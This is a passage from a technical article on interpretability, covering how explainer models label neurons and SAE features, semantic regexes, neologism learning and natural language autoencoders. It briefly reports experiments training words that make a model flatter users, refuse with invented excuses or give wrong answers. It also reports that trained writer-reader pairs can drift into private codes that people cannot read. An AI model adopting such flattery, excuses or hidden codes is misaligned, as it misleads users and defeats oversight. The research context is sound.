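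On four networks left out of training, MILAN's labels were closer in meaning to human descriptions than the labels the captioning model chose by itself, with similarity scores of 0.31 to 0.38 against 0.27 to 0.34. So a mild penalty on generic descriptions made the labels more like what people write. These scores measure agreement with human descriptions, not how well the labels predict activations, and some fluent labels were badly wrong. For example, MILAN labeled one neuron "noodle dishes" although the neuron responded to a mixture that included brass instruments.

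The labels also helped with editing a network. Hernandez and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random names. They found 300 units whose labels contained "text", "word" or "letter". Removing 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points from 58.8%, while removing units without regard to their labels raised it by less than one point. The gain fell to 3.1 points when they didn't use test-like pictures to decide when to stop removing units. This is still a better result than Huang and colleagues got with the GPT-2 labels, which were a poor guide to editing, but here the experimenters had planted the cue and it was easy to name.

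Generic labels are also common for SAE features. He et al. found that among pairs of features whose directions were among the least similar, 15.9% had labels among the most similar on Neuronpedia, compared with 3.7% for their trained explainer. Neither their reward nor their penalty explicitly targets generic labels, but generation scoring still discourages them because text written from a vague label rarely activates the right feature.

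### Choosing among sampled labels

Researchers can also use best-of-n sampling, in which they sample n labels from an ordinary explainer and keep the one with the best score. Because a language model writes every candidate, the labels stay close to ordinary language even though the objective has no readability term.

A label can be selected only if the explainer samples it, so selecting from n samples makes any label at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. With 16 samples, the garbled label from the earlier example has at most a 16-in-a-billion chance of being selected, while the readable label appears among the candidates 81% of the time.

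The KL divergence from the original explainer has an exact value when no two labels have the same score. Let u be the share of the explainer's labels that score below a given one. A randomly sampled label has u spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of n has the density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n

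The average of log u for the best of n labels is −1/n. If labels can have equal scores, the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence. For n = 16, it gives 1.8 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). An explainer trained to always write the garbled label would have a divergence of 20.7 nats.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used best-of-n sampling on all 458,752 neurons in one part of Llama 3.1 8B, labelling the strongest positive and the strongest negative activations separately. They varied the excerpts and the worked example in the prompt to get more diverse candidates, then chose the label with the best simulation score. For a neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "CAB", five of the candidates were:

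| Candidate label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with specific capital letters | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Delimited technical terms | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

All five are easy enough to read, so selection could focus on fidelity. Without that selection, an explainer would often return a fluent but nearly useless label.

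The average score rose quickly over the first few samples and then more slowly. To get good labels from fewer samples, Choi and colleagues took the best of 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons and trained GPT-4o mini to write labels like them. Fifty samples from this new explainer scored as well as about 150 from the old one. The researchers sampled 25 candidates from the new explainer for each published label.

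Training on selected labels and then selecting again also weakens the limit on drift. If the new explainer copied the distribution of selected labels exactly, a text could become 50 × 25 = 1,250 times as probable as it was originally. A label with an initial probability of 10⁻⁹ would still be very unlikely, but repeating the cycle many times would make the limit irrelevant.

The chosen labels scored 0.61 on average for 100 neurons, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's labels. The expert wrote about three labels per neuron and could revise them after seeing their scores, while the model had 25 attempts. So the result shows that sampling and selection work well, but not that the model writes better labels than a person given the same number of attempts.

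Choi and colleagues also warn that their simulator could reward labels that people understand less well. To save money, they had trained a small model to predict activations from machine-written labels, and it might have learned associations between words and activations that people don't share. To check their comparison, they scored the same labels with a larger model that had received no such training. The scores fell to 0.38 for the machine's labels and 0.34 for the expert's, but the machine's relative advantage stayed about the same. This suggests that the learned associations didn't cause the advantage, but it doesn't show that people can use the labels, because both simulators are language models.

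Another weakness is that Choi and colleagues chose each label using 20 texts with the strongest activations and only five random ones, so their method probably has the bias towards broad labels that EleutherAI describes. In pilot work with the finished labels, Choi and colleagues found that users also need to know which related contexts leave a neuron inactive, and they call for a score based on precision. Puri and colleagues found low purity in labels produced in a similar way, which suggests the same problem.

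### Learning from existing labels

An explainer can also learn both properties from examples, if the examples are readable and accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, given only each feature's direction. They tested the trained models' labels with a simulator built using Choi and colleagues' method, and a judge model rated how similar each label was to Neuronpedia's.

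| Where the label comes from | Simulation score | Similarity to Neuronpedia's label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| The most similar feature in the training data | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The labels in the last row are copied from other features, so they are exactly as readable as the training data but predict much less well. Copying the style of good labels is easy, and matching the right label to the right direction is most of the difficulty. Llama's labels scored slightly higher than the ones it had learned from, perhaps because mistakes in individual labels partly cancel out over a large training set. However, the simulator had also learned from Neuronpedia's labels, so it may favour their style.

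Copying works only if enough of the training labels are good. Before training SAEVerbalizer in 2026, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features of one SAE on Neuronpedia. For 155 of them, the excerpts with the strongest activations had no coherent pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the features had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label.

Meng and colleagues therefore filtered the data with a judge model, in two stages:

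1. The judge read up to 12 excerpts with the active tokens marked. It rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the activations were and how specific the label was, and decided which excerpts fitted the label. A feature needed at least 3 on both ratings, and the label had to fit 75% of the excerpts.
2. The judge examined up to eight excerpts more strictly. A feature now needed at least 4 on both ratings, and the label had to fit 87.5% of the excerpts.

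The filter addresses both coherence and fidelity. Under its instructions, the judge gives low ratings to vague labels such as "important words" and to lists of unrelated terms, which removes many incoherent labels. The judge also matches labels with excerpts, which is a rough test of fidelity. The filter doesn't test whether a label is so broad that it also fits texts where the feature is inactive, because the judge never sees such texts.

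Meng and colleagues tested the trained models on features held out from the same filtered data, and a judge decided whether each new label agreed with the Neuronpedia label. Their largest model's labels agreed for 1.6% of features without training, 36.4% with 1,500 training examples, and 52.3% with 48,000. Agreement was 56.1% on a sample restricted to top ratings from the filter, and 80.5% on a similar sample from the start of the dictionary, which contains the features that this SAE's training prioritises.

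The first 1,500 examples produced most of the improvement, so a model can learn to verbalise directions from fairly little data. The scores are generous, though, because the judge accepted labels that were broader or narrower than the reference, or that had a strong direct association with it. The tests also left out features with no coherent pattern, which made up more than three quarters of the inspected sample. This filtering avoids part of the conflict between the two properties by removing the features for which the conflict is probably worst.

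The trained model's label was sometimes shorter and more precise than Neuronpedia's. For a feature that was consistently most active on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the model's was "forever". These examples show that an explainer can improve on the style of its training data, but Meng and colleagues selected them, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

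### Revising a label with counterexamples

Selection fails when none of the candidates is good, or when good and bad labels score the same on the test texts. If all 16 candidates for the feature that is active on "don't stop" and "won't stop" are versions of "the word 'stop'", even the best of them will be too broad.

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 revise labels using its own counterexamples, which can correct a label that is too broad. In this example, GPT-4 might suggest the sentence "The bus came to a stop". The feature stays inactive on that sentence, so GPT-4 has a reason to narrow the label to "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'".

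*NeuronScope* splits a neuron's behaviour into groups and then adds a revision step. The first descriptions are broad, meant to cover as many activations as possible. A final model then repeatedly revises each description, based on which texts activate the neuron, to make it more precise. This order makes sense because counterexamples readily show that a label is too broad, but they reveal a missing trigger only if someone thinks to test it.

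For image networks, Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that can also create and edit its own test images. It proposes inputs, examines the resulting activations and uses them to plan further experiments. It could test the skiing neuron on a picture of pine trees without a skier, even if the dataset contained no such picture.

Revised labels usually stay fluent because a language model writes each version. But a label can grow with each counterexample until it becomes a list of exceptions that few people can apply. A length limit would prevent this but would leave some known errors uncorrected.

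### Probable text can be false or unclear

The main objection to these methods is that a language model's probability measures how expected a text is, not whether a person understands it or whether it is true. He et al. describe a feature that is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 labelled it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". This label is clear and plausible, but a sentence written from it did not activate the feature.

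In the combined objective, the fidelity score is meant to penalize such errors, while the probability term only keeps the language ordinary. This works only if the test includes texts for which the false label predicts the wrong activations.

It is harder to ensure that people understand the label. A label full of programming terms may be probable after excerpts of code, even though most people couldn't use it. Words can also acquire private meanings in probable sentences, as when Lee and colleagues' translation models used "punk" for "child". Such meanings can develop when an explainer is trained repeatedly against the same reader. Sampling labels from an explainer that has never trained with the reader largely avoids them.

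A probability term can also suppress true labels because they are surprising, and these are often the labels that auditors need. One neuron in Hernandez and colleagues' study responds to dog faces and cupcakes. Few people would expect that combination, so a general model of English would give its label a low probability.

A partial solution is to use the probability of a label given the excerpts or images. An explainer that has just processed pictures of dogs and cupcakes should give both a high probability of appearing in the label. Best-of-n sampling uses this probability automatically, because the explainer writes its candidates after reading the excerpts. The result still depends on how good the explainer is. For example, MILAN's captioning model also had the images, but its label left out the cupcakes.

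Choi and colleagues suggest training the simulator on activations that people predict from labels. If the simulator learned to make the same predictions as people, a label that people couldn't use would get a low score, so the objective wouldn't need a separate term for readability. People would have to supply predictions only for the training data, not for every new label. But the simulator would be reliable only for labels similar to those in its training data, and a search could still find strange labels for which its predictions differ from a person's.

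## Can a designed notation or a new word do better than an ordinary sentence?

A designed notation can be clearer than a sentence when a feature responds to a particular string or word form, because it states exactly what has to match. When AI experts tried labels in one such notation, they did at least as well as with prose on nine of twelve features, but the labels did worse than the best prose on several automatic tests. A new word is meant for cases where English has no short expression for what a feature responds to. But people seeing the word for the first time learn nothing from the word itself, and a language model's own description of it can be misleading.

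### A notation for labels

Boggust, Ren and colleagues introduced semantic regexes in October 2025, in *Semantic Regexes*. The name comes from regular expressions, or regexes, which programmers use to search text for patterns of characters. Semantic regexes can also match by meaning, unlike the token patterns of N2G. The notation has these basic elements:

| Element | Example | What the example matches |
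|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Anything in the category, such as "red" or "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |

Elements can follow one another, a vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes an element optional. For example, `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy". The researchers chose the elements by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding an element whenever a pattern recurred, until they could describe every feature they examined.

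One feature is active on "54". GPT-4o mini's prose label for it starts with "The presence of the sequence 54" and goes on to mention years, times and events. The semantic regex is `[:symbol 54:]`, which clearly excludes "fifty-four", while the phrase "the number 54" could be read as including it.

The feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" takes two steps to translate. If it is inactive on "stopped", the word itself has to be `[:symbol stop:]`. The two possible words before it become `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])`, so the whole label is:

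`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

The notation can't mark which part of a match the feature is active on. The pattern matches the phrase "don't stop", but the feature is active only on "stop". One of the worked examples the researchers gave GPT-4o mini has the same problem. Its feature is active on "the" in phrases like "three times the rate", but the label also covers the number and the amount.

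A field is also only as clear as its name. With `[:field color:]`, the reader has to decide whether "transparent" counts as a color. The notation can therefore still be vague, but readers can expect the vagueness to be in the fields, because the symbols are literal.

### How well semantic regexes predict activations

Boggust and colleagues scored labels for 100 features per layer from three SAEs, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels and also acted as the reader. It wrote each semantic regex from ten excerpts. For comparison, it also wrote prose labels by two methods, an older one that follows Bills and colleagues and uses five excerpts per feature, and a newer one that follows Paulo and colleagues and uses 20.

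The researchers tested for non-inferiority, which here means statistically ruling out that semantic regexes score more than 5% below prose. They showed non-inferiority for clarity on all three SAEs, detection on GPT-2, and responsiveness on the larger Gemma SAE. Responsiveness, another FADE score, is high if texts that fit the label activate the feature more strongly than other texts do. Each cell of the table gives the average for semantic regexes, followed by the average for the newer prose method.

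| Test | GPT-2 small | Gemma, smaller SAE | Gemma, larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Responsiveness | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Purity | 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.75 |

I think the paper is too generous in concluding that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. That conclusion holds for clarity, but the newer prose labels have the higher average on every other test in the table, and the differences in purity are large. Even the detection result for GPT-2 was close, since the two averages differ by nearly the whole margin.

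One would expect high clarity and low purity from labels that are too narrow, since narrowness lowers only purity. The reader model may also have applied the labels too strictly. For example, the notation doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` covers "Fruit" with a capital letter, and a strict reader would reject texts containing "Fruit" even when they activate the feature.

Semantic regexes beat the older prose method on clarity for all three SAEs, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for two of them. But the prose method was given only half as many excerpts, so the notation may not be the reason for the higher scores.

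The low scores could partly be due to GPT-4o mini's unfamiliarity with the notation. It had seen only a brief description and four examples, and it sometimes made grammatical mistakes. If this were the main problem, a stronger model should narrow the gap between semantic regexes and prose labels. When the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-4o on 520 GPT-2 features, the purity of semantic regexes rose from 0.68 to 0.74. But the purity of the newer prose labels also rose, from 0.81 to 0.86, so the gap hardly changed.

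### Length and consistency

The semantic regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the newer prose method and 55 for the older one. Much of this difference comes from how GPT-4o mini writes prose. Its label for the "54" feature has 111 characters, but "The number 54, written in digits" has only 32 and is easier to understand. The older method's median was only 14 characters longer than that of the semantic regexes, so telling the explainer to write shorter prose might achieve most of the same reduction.

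Semantic regexes were also more consistent than prose labels. Boggust and colleagues took five features from each layer of GPT-2 and labeled each feature five times, using a different random sample of its active excerpts each time. The labels were identical 33.6% of the time with semantic regexes, 12.2% with the older prose method and never with the newer one. Identical labels make it easier to find redundant features. Two Gemma features in different layers were active on "Advertisement", and both got the label `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. Their prose labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", which a program comparing strings would treat as different.

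This test counts two sentences as different even when they mean the same thing, so the prose labels could score 0% without contradicting each other. Most repeated semantic regexes still differed. Some of these differences are harmless, because a label can often be written correctly in more than one way. For instance, `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])` adds almost nothing to `[:symbol German:]`.

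The fixed structure also makes it possible to count the parts of a label. In a sample of 1,000 features per layer, labels for later layers had more elements on average and used more fields, which agrees with other evidence that later layers represent more complex and abstract things. These counts are a rough measure of complexity, since a feature with several unrelated triggers can also have a long label.

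### The user study

To see whether people can use these labels, Boggust and colleagues recruited 24 AI experts from their organisation. They chose 12 varied features of GPT-2 small, five from early layers, four from middle layers and three from late layers. For each feature, both the semantic regex and the newer method's prose label scored above 75% on detection, and the researchers checked by hand that the labels were accurate.

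Each participant saw three features with prose labels and three others with semantic regexes. For each label, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss, meaning a phrase that almost fits the label but should leave the feature inactive. The researchers ran the phrases through GPT-2 and calculated:

score = highest activation among the matching phrases − activation on the near miss

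A high score means the participant could tell what does and doesn't activate the feature. On 9 of the 12 features, the average score with semantic regexes was at least as high as with prose.

About six people saw each feature in each format, so these averages are noisy. If the two formats were equally good and there were no ties, semantic regexes would still come out ahead on at least nine of twelve features about 7% of the time. The researchers say they wanted qualitative insight from this study rather than a precise estimate, and the individual responses are more informative than the count.

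Extra detail in the prose labels misled some people. One feature was active on variants of "expected to", and its prose label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant took this as a condition for activation and offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, because the sentence doesn't anticipate anything. The sentence activated the feature strongly. People normally assume that a detail in a description is there for a reason, but the explainer had only added a general remark about how English speakers use the phrase. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, can't include such a remark.

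Another feature was active on times followed by "p.m.". Everyone who saw the label `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their matching phrases. The prose label referred to hours in the "p.m." format, which one participant took to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.".

Prose labels clearly did better on two features. One was active on days of the week within full sentences, and many people who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote just "Monday", which activated it only slightly. The prose label, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases that activated the feature much more strongly. The words "indicating specific events" are the same kind of loose addition as the remark about anticipation, but here they happened to help. I don't think the people who wrote "Monday" misunderstood their label, because it didn't mention that the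 day should appear in a full sentence.

### Where the notation falls short

Some semantic regexes are too terse. The label `[:field musician:]` was given to a feature that activates on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader would expect the feature to activate on "guitarist" too. The English label "names of famous musicians" avoids this mistake in four words. Boggust and colleagues suggest extending the notation with forms like `[:field musician.name:]` and a marker for whether capital letters matter. Each addition would make labels more exact but give readers more to learn.

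The notation doesn't help much with polysemantic features either. `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]` is odd but readable. For a more entangled feature, the explainer produced a long list of alternatives that included "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow, all under the context "syntax". A person can parse this label and still not understand how the feature relates to the items in it.

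The study also can't show how well people outside the field would understand the notation. Huang and colleagues had worried that structured languages would require specialised training. The participants needed little, and they asked more questions about the prose labels than about the notation, but all of them worked with language models and many had probably used ordinary regular expressions before. A doctor or lawyer auditing a model might find the notation much harder. Every label in the study was also accurate, so the results don't show how readers would handle the wrong labels they would meet in practice.

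### Concepts without words

Every semantic regex still depends on existing words, because the explainer has to name the field. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing words aren't enough and that researchers should develop new ones, or neologisms.

They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Some exist only in people, some only in machines, and even a concept that both seem to have, such as positive or negative sentiment, probably differs in its details. As an example of concepts that only a machine has, they cite work on the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers found concepts that human players lacked and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles. So people can understand a concept even if they don't yet have a word for it.

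Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give several reasons for coining a word instead of repeating a description. A word is shorter, and people can combine it with other words, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse". To stay in use, it also has to be specific enough to be informative and general enough to apply often. Finally, a new word reduces confirmation bias. OpenAI found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Calling it "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind readers that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. This is a real drawback of natural labels, because readers may assume a familiar word has its usual meaning even where that meaning doesn't fit.

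Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long enough description in existing English words may be able to express any concept, but they argue that it would often be cumbersome. Their case for new words is therefore mostly about length. This fits the earlier finding that readable labels lose predictive power mainly because they have to be short and coherent.

Another objection is that machines will come to share human concepts as they improve. The reply is that machines with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack. This is plausible for chess, but we can't infer from it how many features of a language model have no English name.

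### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a method for adding new words to a language model. A model represents each token in its vocabulary by an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as its input. The method changes only one of these lists:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary, for example "~short", and copy its embedding from an unrelated word.
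2. Collect questions that each have one response showing the concept and one that doesn't. Add "Give me a ~short answer" to every question.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the model prefers the responses that show the concept. Everything else in the model stays frozen.

Let g(y) be how much training has raised the log probability of a response y. With y⁺ for the response that shows the concept and y⁻ for the other one, the loss is:

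loss = −log σ(β[g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)]) − log σ(β g(y⁺))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term is small when training has favoured the right response over the wrong one, and the second is small when the right response has also become more probable than it was before training. Because the rest of the model is frozen, its answers don't change unless somebody uses the new word.

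The researchers taught Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, words for seven concepts, then asked it what each word meant, a method they call self-verbalization. They asked Gemma twelve questions, such as what "~wrong" responses are like, and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the answers into one instruction. They also asked Gemma for synonyms.

The plug-in test replaced the new word in the prompt with the instruction or a synonym and measured the model's behaviour on 100 new questions. For each replacement, the table shows how much of the difference between the model's normal responses and the training examples it reproduced.

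| What the word was trained to cause | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the new words reproduced 92% of the difference and the descriptions 83%. The descriptions' score is impressive because the training data contained no descriptions of the words. But the plug-in test, like other tests with a model as the reader, doesn't measure whether a person would learn the right thing from the text.

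For example, the researchers trained the word for wrong answers on responses that were factually wrong or otherwise flawed. Its description is a request for a random word or string of characters, with spelling mistakes and no coherent explanations. The description scored 127% because gibberish is even less correct than the training examples, but a reader would never guess that the word stood for false answers. The description for refusals is even worse. It is advice to use vague or truncated phrases and odd symbols, while the training responses contained made-up excuses for not answering.

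For the new word that makes the model say "like", the description specifies a solitary, introspective and slightly awkward tone. It also mentions the filler "like", but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini inferred this from Gemma's writing style, which would mean that Gemma used the new word correctly but failed to describe it.

### Machine-only synonyms

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and then wrote "Repeat."

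The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on the model. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Melamed and colleagues' garbled prompts also transferred between models, so this result adds to the evidence that models share associations that people don't have.

Gemma's explanation of the synonym was false. It described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and then listed "no", "absence", "void" and similar words. A researcher who read only that explanation would have concluded that the word was about negation. The plug-in test showed that "lack" affects the length of answers, but it couldn't show why.

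Most of the other synonyms had weaker effects. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer raised flattery from 1.6 to 3.3 on a ten-point scale, which is 25% of the difference. "Nonfunctional" reproduced 44% of the difference for refusals, and people could probably guess that connection. The strongest synonym was "statement", which reproduced 86% of the difference for single-sentence answers and has an obvious connection to them.

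Some of the synonyms may also come from the existing word whose embedding the researchers copied to start each new word. The new word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The new words for flattery and for using "like" both started as copies of "single". Gemma gave "unique" as a synonym for the flattery word, and "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" for the other. These synonyms fit the starting word at least as well as the concept. Asking for synonyms before training would show how much the training had added.

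*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method with Mistral 7B and got more sensible synonyms. The model gave "brief" and "succinct" for a word that shortens answers, and "childlike" and "simple" for one that makes answers suitable for children. But when Park and colleagues asked it to describe the second word, it sometimes invented words such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". They suspect these were attempts to produce the new word itself, which had never appeared in a training response.

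### Pointing to a concept without explaining it

A new word lets a person refer to a concept, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim themselves warn that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. If researchers named the "54" feature "blick", nobody could predict the feature's activations from that name, even though the name would be short and easy to pronounce.

A word can trigger a behaviour without working as a name for it, even for the model. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, train new words for a different purpose, to tie unwanted behaviour to a word that users can't type. In a pilot study with two small Qwen models, they tested whether a model could recognise a word's concept in a text and consistently pick which of two texts showed more of it. Words trained only in requests like "Give me a ~short answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases. Words trained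 with questions about the concept passed for every model and concept, although one of the 18 training runs narrowly failed.

A reader needs to be able to judge from a feature label whether a given text will activate the feature. Most work on new words has aimed at controlling models instead, as in *Neologism Learning* or *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which uses new words to add skills to a model. A word that controls a model well may still be useless as a label.

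These experiments also provide little evidence about concepts that English lacks, since most of the training responses came from plain English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." For concepts that English can already express, an ordinary sentence can do about as well as a new word, or better. In Park and colleagues' tests, the English instruction reproduced 94.8% of the difference for short answers, and the new word reproduced 95.5%. For answers suited to children, the instruction reproduced 85.7% and the new word 69.2%.

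New words had a clearer advantage for a concept that is hard to put into an instruction. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to make Gemma produce responses that were more probable under Gemini, a stronger model, than a reference response. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the word and 28% with five examples in the prompt instead of the word. But a person who uses the word successfully still doesn't know what makes those responses more probable.

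In a small experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to learn from a new word, "good_M". They had Gemma score its own responses, then trained the word to stand for the responses Gemma scored highest. Asking for an extremely good_M tiramisu recipe produced an effusive one, and asking for an extremely not good_M recipe produced a refusal. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. This suggests that Gemma rates refusals poorly, but the researchers learned it by reading the responses, and they could have learned it without the word by reading the ones Gemma had already scored.

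### What a person has to learn

People have to learn what a new word means before it is useful as a label, either from a description or from examples. A description brings back the problem of finding good English. Examples avoid that problem, but people need enough of them. If a reader considers 1,000 meanings possible, and each example of a text that does or doesn't activate the feature rules out half of the remaining meanings, about ten examples are enough to identify the right one. Real examples are usually less informative, because most random texts would leave the feature inactive under almost any meaning the reader is considering. Near misses, such as "The bus came to a stop" for the "don't stop" feature, rule out more meanings.

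The semantic regex study's task could also test whether someone has learned a new word. If people can write new phrases that activate the feature, and near misses that don't, they understand the word well enough to use it as a label. Repeating the definition or recognising the examples from the lesson would be much weaker evidence of understanding.

Learning a word is worth the effort only if people use it often enough:

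uses needed = effort of learning the word / effort saved per use

If the examples that teach a new word take 200 words to read and the new word replaces a 20-word description, the reader saves 19 words per use and breaks even after 11 uses. A new word could therefore make sense for a concept that comes up throughout the study of a model. But the GPT-2 SAE has 24,576 features, and an auditor who looks at most of them only once would be better off with clumsy descriptions than with new words.

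Some meanings will also be too hard for most readers to learn. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim borrow the idea from education research that people can learn, with help, only things just beyond their current abilities. The four players who learned AlphaZero's concepts were among the best in the world, and a beginner given the same lessons would probably have learned very little.

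## What happens when explanations are trained to reconstruct activations?

Researchers at Anthropic trained one language model to describe activations and another to rebuild the activations from the descriptions. Reconstruction improved a great deal and the text stayed readable, although the writing got steadily worse. Text can give a low reconstruction error without being readable. The researchers kept the text readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries and then penalising the describing model for moving away from that starting point. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text.

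Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published this method in May 2026 and call it a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The writer and the reader are both trained, so the recoding argument applies in full. Any private code that the two models can learn would work as well as English for reconstructing activations.

### From activation to text and back

An NLA involves three copies of one language model. The target model is the frozen original, whose activations the researchers want to explain. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. One round trip has four steps:

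1. The target model processes a text. The researchers record its activation h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and scale it to length 1.
2. They multiply h by a constant and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt, where the embedding of a word would normally go. The prompt asks for four or five snippets of text that describe the vector.
3. The verbalizer writes an explanation z.
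4. The reconstructor reads z. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ.

Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between h and ĥ. To report the result, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

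Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Guessing h̄ every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

As with the simulation score, the wording of the explanation z counts only through the reader's prediction, which here is ĥ.

### Two models learning at once

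In each training step, the verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch. The two models then learn from these explanations in different ways.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It predicts an activation from an explanation, and each training step adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error between the prediction and the true activation.

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because its output is a sample of words and the error doesn't change smoothly when one word replaces another. Its reward is the accuracy of the reconstruction. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm that compares explanations of the same activation. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25, training makes the one with an error of 0.20 more likely and the one with an error of 0.30 less likely.

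Each training step treats the reconstructor as fixed, but the reconstructor changes slightly between steps. If the verbalizer starts using a word in an odd way, the reconstructor can learn that use, which then earns a higher reward. This kind of feedback loop may be why Lee and colleagues' translation models came to use "punk" for "child".

### The warm start and the KL penalty

An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never received one of its own later activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

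Claude is instructed to list in its summary the four or five features of a text that a language model would find most important for predicting the next words. For example, one text about Korean history breaks off in the middle of the word "Joseon". Claude's summary lists the need to finish the dynasty's name, the formal style of the chronicle, and the move to a cabinet meeting the following day.

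Claude never sees the activation, so its summary is only a guess about what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The warm start teaches the verbalizer a readable format, but also Claude's guesses about what a language model pays attention to.

During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty keeps the verbalizer's distribution over texts close to its distribution after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld attribute the verbalizer's readable English to the warm start and this penalty.

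The warm start probably also helps because both models then already share English as a working code, and a sudden switch to another would make the reconstruction worse at first.

### Better reconstruction, worse writing

The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

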